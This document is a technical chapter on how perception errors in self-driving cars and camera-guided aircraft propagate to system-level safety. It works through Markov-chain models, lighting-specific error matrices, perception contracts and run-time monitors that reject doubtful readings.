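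A network that is easier to prove things about may also be worse at its task. The researchers compared three networks for estimating the distance, giving each about 10 hours of computation. They verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network, but only 10 with a much larger network that uses attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image to each other. The larger network's average error was 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the small one.

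## How wrong facts affect the whole system, and when to withhold them

A car takes dozens of images as it approaches a red light, and it can misread some of them without harm. If the network reads the light as green in one early frame, it can correct the mistake in the next frame while the car still has room to stop. The same mistake in the last few frames sends the car into the junction. To find out how much a wrong fact matters, an engineer has to follow the errors through the car's braking and movement.

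### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix records how often a network gives each output for each true state. In the earlier example of 500 foggy images of a red light, the network output "red" or "unknown" for 92% of them, and the car brakes in both cases. For the other 8%, it output "green" or detected no light, and the car drives on.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine such rates with a car's controller. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to other states. For every state *s* of the car, a program goes through the answers *y* that the network can give and works out which state *s*′ the controller would then produce:

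P(*s* → *s*′) = sum of P(*y* | true scene) over all answers *y* that lead from *s* to *s*′

The probabilities on the right come straight from the confusion matrix.

Suppose the car's state is the number of road cells left before the stop line and its speed in cells per step. If the car brakes, its speed falls by 1. Otherwise it rises by 1, up to a maximum of 2. The car then moves as many cells as its new speed. The light stays red throughout.

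| Cells left, speed | If the car brakes (92%) | If it drives on (8%) | Chance of entering on red (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | stops | enters | 8 |
| 0, 2 | enters | enters | 100 |
| 1, 1 | stops | enters | 8 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 1 | enters | 15.36 |
| 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 15.36 |
| 3, 1 | stops | 1, 2 | 1.23 |
| 4, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 2.36 |

Each row uses the results of the rows above it. From 4 cells away at speed 2, the chance is 0.92 × 1.23% + 0.08 × 15.36% = 2.36%. From 2 cells away at the same speed, it is more than six times as high, even though the network is no worse.

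Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this arithmetic for much larger chains. They accept rules in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so an engineer can state a rule such as "never enter on red" directly.

In Badithela and colleagues' own example, a car drives along a row of 65 cells and must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the pavement beside cell 57. Their made-up network recognises a pedestrian in 10 of 15 images, reports some other object in 2, and reports an empty pavement in 3. If the car's top speed is 1, it can stop in a single step, so only the last image matters and it stops with a probability of 10/15, or 67%. If it starts at speed 10, it has to slow down at every step. The network must then avoid "empty" nine times in a row and answer "pedestrian" at the end:

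(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089

The paper prints 0.895 for this product, which is ten times too high. Correcting the error strengthens the paper's argument, because the same confusion matrix gives a 67% chance of stopping for a slow car and a 9% chance for a fast one.

The car must also not stop when there is no pedestrian. Raising the network's recall for pedestrians makes the car stop for them more often but also causes more needless stops. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either precision or recall cannot satisfy all the rules. The chain needs a separate rate for each kind of error, such as red read as green and green read as red, because these errors lead the car to different states.

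### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A Markov chain of this kind needs a finite list of states, so the researchers divided the distance into five bands and the angle into three. The network chose the correct distance band for 62% of 11,108 test images and the correct angle band for 70%.

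| True heading | Read as left (%) | Read as straight (%) | Read as right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Straight | 30.4 | 67.5 | 2.1 |
| Right | 10.7 | 37.7 | 51.6 |

The network classified 211 of 1,972 right headings as left, and the controller may respond to that error by turning the plane further right. The network confused the left and right sides of the line in 8 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues' statement that it makes no blatant errors, such as confusing the two sides, is therefore nearly true of position but not of heading.

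The plane fails if it is more than 8 m from the line or more than 35° off course. The published matrices, controller and motion rules are simple enough that one such failure can be traced by hand. A plane that starts straight on the line has a 27% chance of an unnecessary right turn at the first command, mainly because the network often misclassifies "straight" as "left". This turn leaves the plane to the right of the line and pointing right. The next command then has a 3.7% chance of being another right turn, which would take the plane past 35°. The chance of failing this way after two commands is therefore about 1%.

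For longer journeys, the researchers used the model checker PRISM, which took less than 0.1 seconds for a typical query with a horizon of 30 steps. Unlike proofs that track every neuron, the calculation takes no longer for a larger network, because the chain contains only the network's error rates. But the result depends on the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that these images represent the conditions in which the plane will operate and that those conditions do not change. To allow for the limited number of images, they also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but they could not get beyond a horizon of 4 steps within two hours.

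### One matrix for all weather

Suppose a network misreads a red light in 1% of clear images and 40% of foggy ones, and that 10% of drives take place in fog. A single matrix pooled over all images shows an error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. Suppose also that the car enters the junction only if it misreads three frames in a row. According to the pooled matrix, the probability of this is

0.049³ = 0.00012

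which is about one approach in 8,500. But the weather does not change from frame to frame. If errors are independent within each kind of weather, the probability is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.4³ = 0.0064

or about one approach in 156. The pooled matrix makes the car look more than 50 times safer than it is, because it spreads the fog errors thinly over all drives.

Pooling can also make a car look more dangerous than it is. If a single misread frame out of three were enough to cause the failure, the pooled matrix would give a 14% chance of failure, when the true chance is 10.5%.

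Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found a large effect of this kind in TaxiNet. They split its test images into bright and dark ones, and the network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. In dark images where the plane was on the line and heading straight, the network output "on the line, heading left" more often (621 images) than the correct answer (499). In bright images, the counts were 44 and 964.

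The researchers built a separate chain for each kind of light and combined them. The table gives the highest probability of failure over two consecutive periods of 20 steps. The columns describe where the plane has at least a 90% probability of starting.

| Light in the two periods | Straight on the line | Within 4.8 m of the line | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
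| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled matrix | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

For a plane that starts straight on the line, the pooled matrix overstates the risk tenfold in constant bright light and understates it by almost half in constant darkness. Darkness followed by bright light is riskier than the reverse, probably because a plane that has drifted in the dark begins the bright period in a bad position.

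To combine periods efficiently, the program summarises each one by two tables. *b* lists the probability of failure from every starting state, and *A* lists the probabilities of ending in every other state without having failed. For two periods in a row, the failure probabilities are

*b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂

so the program adds the failures of the second period, weighted by where the first one leaves the plane.

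Watson and colleagues bound the chance of failure when the order of conditions isn't known in advance. If a plane that meets a starting condition has at most an ε chance of failing in any period, and still meets that condition if it survives, then its chance of failing within *k* periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. For bright and dark periods in any order, they proved this with ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52% after two periods and 97% after ten, which is valid but of little practical use. For bright light alone, they proved it with ε = 0.01, which gives 10% after ten periods. They advise caution about all the absolute numbers because the models of the plane and its movement are so simple.

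The conditions can also be kinds of track segment, rather than weather or light. In the same study, a simulated model racing car used a laser scanner instead of a camera, and the researchers kept a separate matrix for each kind of segment. With a good start, the car failed with a probability of up to 34% over four left turns, 7% over four right turns and 0% over four straights.

Even a separate matrix for each condition can fail to show that errors are linked. In the fog example, the network might misread each foggy frame independently with a probability of 40%, as the calculation assumed, or the fog might hide the lamp in every frame of 40% of foggy drives. The matrix for fog would be the same in both cases, but the probability of three wrong frames in a row would rise from 0.0064 in the first to 0.04 in the second.

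### Ranges of error rates

A finite set of test images gives only an estimate of an error rate. If a detector finds an obstacle in 90 of 100 images taken 40 to 45 m away, a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 82% to 95%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses such ranges in the model instead of single numbers. The model checker then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that the ranges allow.

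A model with 20 distance bands has 20 intervals, which must all be right at once. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval needs 99.75% confidence, which makes it wider. The researchers widen it further because a detector usually does better at 40 m than at 45 m, while the interval covers only the average over the band. They fit a smooth curve to the detection rate at all distances and extend both ends of each interval by the amount the curve changes within the band. If the curve falls from 92% to 88%, the interval from 82% to 95% becomes 78% to 99%. Narrower bands need less of this extension, but each contains fewer images, which increases the widening from the higher confidence level.

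The test used the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator, with a parked car as the obstacle. The models were built from 181,000 images collected over 500 drives at 6 m/s. In another 500 drives, which started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the moving car crashed 330 times. The range from the full method contained the observed rate of safe drives at every band width tested, while the range from an earlier method that used single detection rates never did. Without the correction for changes within a band, the method worked only with narrow bands.

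The guarantee requires the smooth curve to capture at least the true change within every band, and Cleaveland and colleagues say that this largely held in their tests. The formula for the intervals also assumes that images are independent, but each of the 500 drives supplied about 360 images, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

A model built from images of one city may also be wrong for another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that a new environment's rates fall within the ranges the existing model allows. Suppose the model allows detection rates from 85% to 95%, and in the new city the detector finds 80 of 100 traffic lights. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate lies in the allowed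 range is below 10%, so engineers shouldn't rely on the old safety result there. If the probability were 97%, they could be 97% confident that the result carries over. Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulations, a waypoint task and a simple car that has to climb a hill, and report that it reliably distinguished familiar from changed environments.

### Contracts for distances and positions

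When the extracted fact is a distance, the size of the errors matters more than their frequency. A perception contract specifies which estimates the network may return for each true state. The contract is useful if the network returns only permitted estimates under all the listed conditions and the car is safe with any permitted estimate.

Suppose the car needs 30 m to stop and brakes when the estimated distance falls below 40 m. When the light is really 30 m away, the estimate must be below 40 m, so the contract can permit overestimates of just under 10 m. Engineers find that the error stays below 6 m in clear weather and light fog but reaches 15 m in dense fog, so no contract for all three conditions is both true of the network and safe for the car. A contract that covers only clear weather and light fog and permits errors up to 6 m is both true and safe, but the car must not rely on the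 estimated distance in dense fog.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) automated this process and applied it to an aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds marked points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The simulated approach starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m, and the aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes. The researchers varied the ambient brightness and the angle of the sun.

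The program learns the permitted set from examples. It first fits the typical estimate for each true state, then fits a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the observed estimates. The number of examples needed is

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the tolerated gap between the share in the sample and the true share, and δ is the risk that the gap is larger. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this gives about 34,500, and the researchers used 40,000. The program then calculates every position the aircraft could reach if the estimates stay in the permitted set. If some of these positions lie outside the boxes, it removes the light conditions with the largest errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups, and tries again.

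After 12 rounds, the program found a set of light conditions that kept the calculated positions in the boxes. Some of the conditions it removed were unexpected: at nearly normal brightness, certain sun angles caused so much glare that the network could not find the runway points. In dimmer light, the same angles helped because the sun made up for the missing light. For another set of starting positions, the program found a combination of positions and light conditions that leads to failure, and all 30 landings simulated from that combination left the boxes.

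The contract does not hold for every estimate, although the safety proof assumes that it does. The researchers aimed for a set that contains at least 90% of the estimates, and the final one contained 92.4% of those in the sample. In 30 simulated landings under the approved conditions, it contained 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates, which leaves about 14 per landing outside the set. All 30 landings stayed within the boxes, although one left the range of positions that the program had calculated. By the usual formula, 30 landings without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

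There is better evidence that the program removed the right conditions. Under the removed conditions, 8 of 10 landings failed. In a second study, a drone had to fly through a series of gates in varying fog and light. It succeeded in all 20 flights under the approved conditions and failed in 19 of 20 under other conditions.

### Rejecting a reading during operation

A list of unsafe conditions helps only if the car can detect when it is in one of them. A run-time monitor checks each image, or the network's activations for that image, and withholds the fact if the check fails.

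Păsăreanu and colleagues added such a monitor to TaxiNet. From 5,554 other images, a program learned rules that identify bad estimates, defined as those off by more than 1 m or 5°. Each rule combines thresholds on several neurons in the network's last layers. One rule applied to 755 of the images, and the network's estimate was bad for all of them. On the main test set, the monitor rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images. The published matrices with and without the monitor show its effect on the headings.

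| True heading | Wrong readings rejected | Right readings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 774 of 2,287 (34%) | 723 of 4,748 (15%) |
| Left | 2 of 91 (2%) | 108 of 2,010 (5%) |
| Right | 367 of 955 (38%) | 9 of 1,017 (1%) |
| All | 1,143 of 3,333 (34%) | 840 of 7,775 (11%) |

The monitor missed two thirds of the wrong readings, and accuracy rose only from 70% to 76%. But it rejected 64% of the most dangerous errors, in which the network read a right heading as left. In the two-command example, the probability of turning past 35° falls from about 1% to 0.4%. Rejection may also have been justified for some of the 840 correct readings, because an angle can be more than 5° off and still fall in the correct band.

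A monitor with these rates would be much less useful for a more accurate network. Suppose a traffic light detector is wrong about 100 of 10,000 facts, and the monitor again rejects 34% of the wrong facts and 11% of the right ones. It withholds 34 wrong facts and 1,089 right ones, or about 32 right facts for every wrong one. The error rate among the remaining facts falls only from 1% to 0.74%.

When the monitor rejects a picture, TaxiNet takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If each picture had an independent 0.179 chance of rejection, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If the monitor instead rejected every picture on a dark stretch of taxiway and none elsewhere, ten rejections in a row would be certain on that stretch. The researchers' model is also optimistic because the plane takes all ten pictures before it moves again. A car at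 50 km/h with a camera running at 40 frames per second travels 3.5 m while taking ten pictures.

Hu and colleagues, who used CLIP concepts to locate faults in a classifier, also proposed using them in a run-time monitor. For each answer, a program records how often comparisons such as wheels > ears hold on images the network classified correctly and on images it misclassified. The monitor makes the same comparisons on a new image and rejects the network's answer if the resulting pattern is closer to that of the misclassified images.

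For example, suppose the comparison red light > tail lamp holds in 95% of the images in which the answer "red" is right and 30% of those in which it is wrong, while traffic light > billboard holds in 90% and 40%, respectively. If neither comparison holds for a new image, the monitor withholds "red". It has less evidence to use when an error is unlike those recorded in advance. It also reads the concepts from the network's own embedding, so it cannot distinguish a tail lamp from a traffic light if the network represents them identically.

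A small, separately trained concept model avoids this weakness. It receives only the image region inside the detector's box and checks for parts that a traffic light should have, such as a dark housing and a round lamp. If they are missing, the program rejects the detection, which can remove a tail lamp that the detector mistook for a red light. The check can't recover a red light that the detector missed, because there is no box to check. It may also reject a real light whose housing is hard to see at night, so when the program rejects a detection, it should change the fact to "unknown" rather than "false".

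If the car brakes for "unknown", each needless rejection by the monitor can cause a stop that drivers behind may not expect. If the car asks a person for help instead, requests can pile up, as they did for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut. Tests of a monitor should therefore report the rejection rate in each condition, because a low average can hide a condition in which the monitor rejects nearly everything.

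### Giving the planner several possible scenes

A withheld fact gives the planner no information, even if the image ruled out some possibilities. Azran and colleagues instead extract probabilities from a vision-language model and let the planner work with a set of possible complete descriptions of the scene, each with its own probability. A "null" answer from the model leaves these probabilities unchanged.

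Suppose the car sees a red light on the left and a green one on the right, and the program cannot tell which governs its lane. There are two possible scenes, one in which the left light governs the lane and one in which the right light does, each with a probability of 0.5. If the program passed these on as two separate facts, a planner that treats them as independent would give a 25% probability to neither light governing the lane. Passing on the set of scenes excludes this case, in which nothing would require the car to brake.

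The planner can search for an action that is safe in every scene in the set. Here it can slow down, which is safe in either case, and look for an arrow on the road that shows which light applies. If it had to choose one scene, it would be wrong half the time.

Each uncertain fact can double the number of possible scenes, so ten facts give up to 1,024. The planner can keep only the most likely scenes, adding them until their total probability reaches 99%. A plan that is safe in all of them is then at least 99% likely to be safe, if the probabilities are right. They can be badly wrong if the program multiplies the odds from several frames with the same glare. The planner may then drop the scene with the red light, so its next plan could be unsafe if the light is red.
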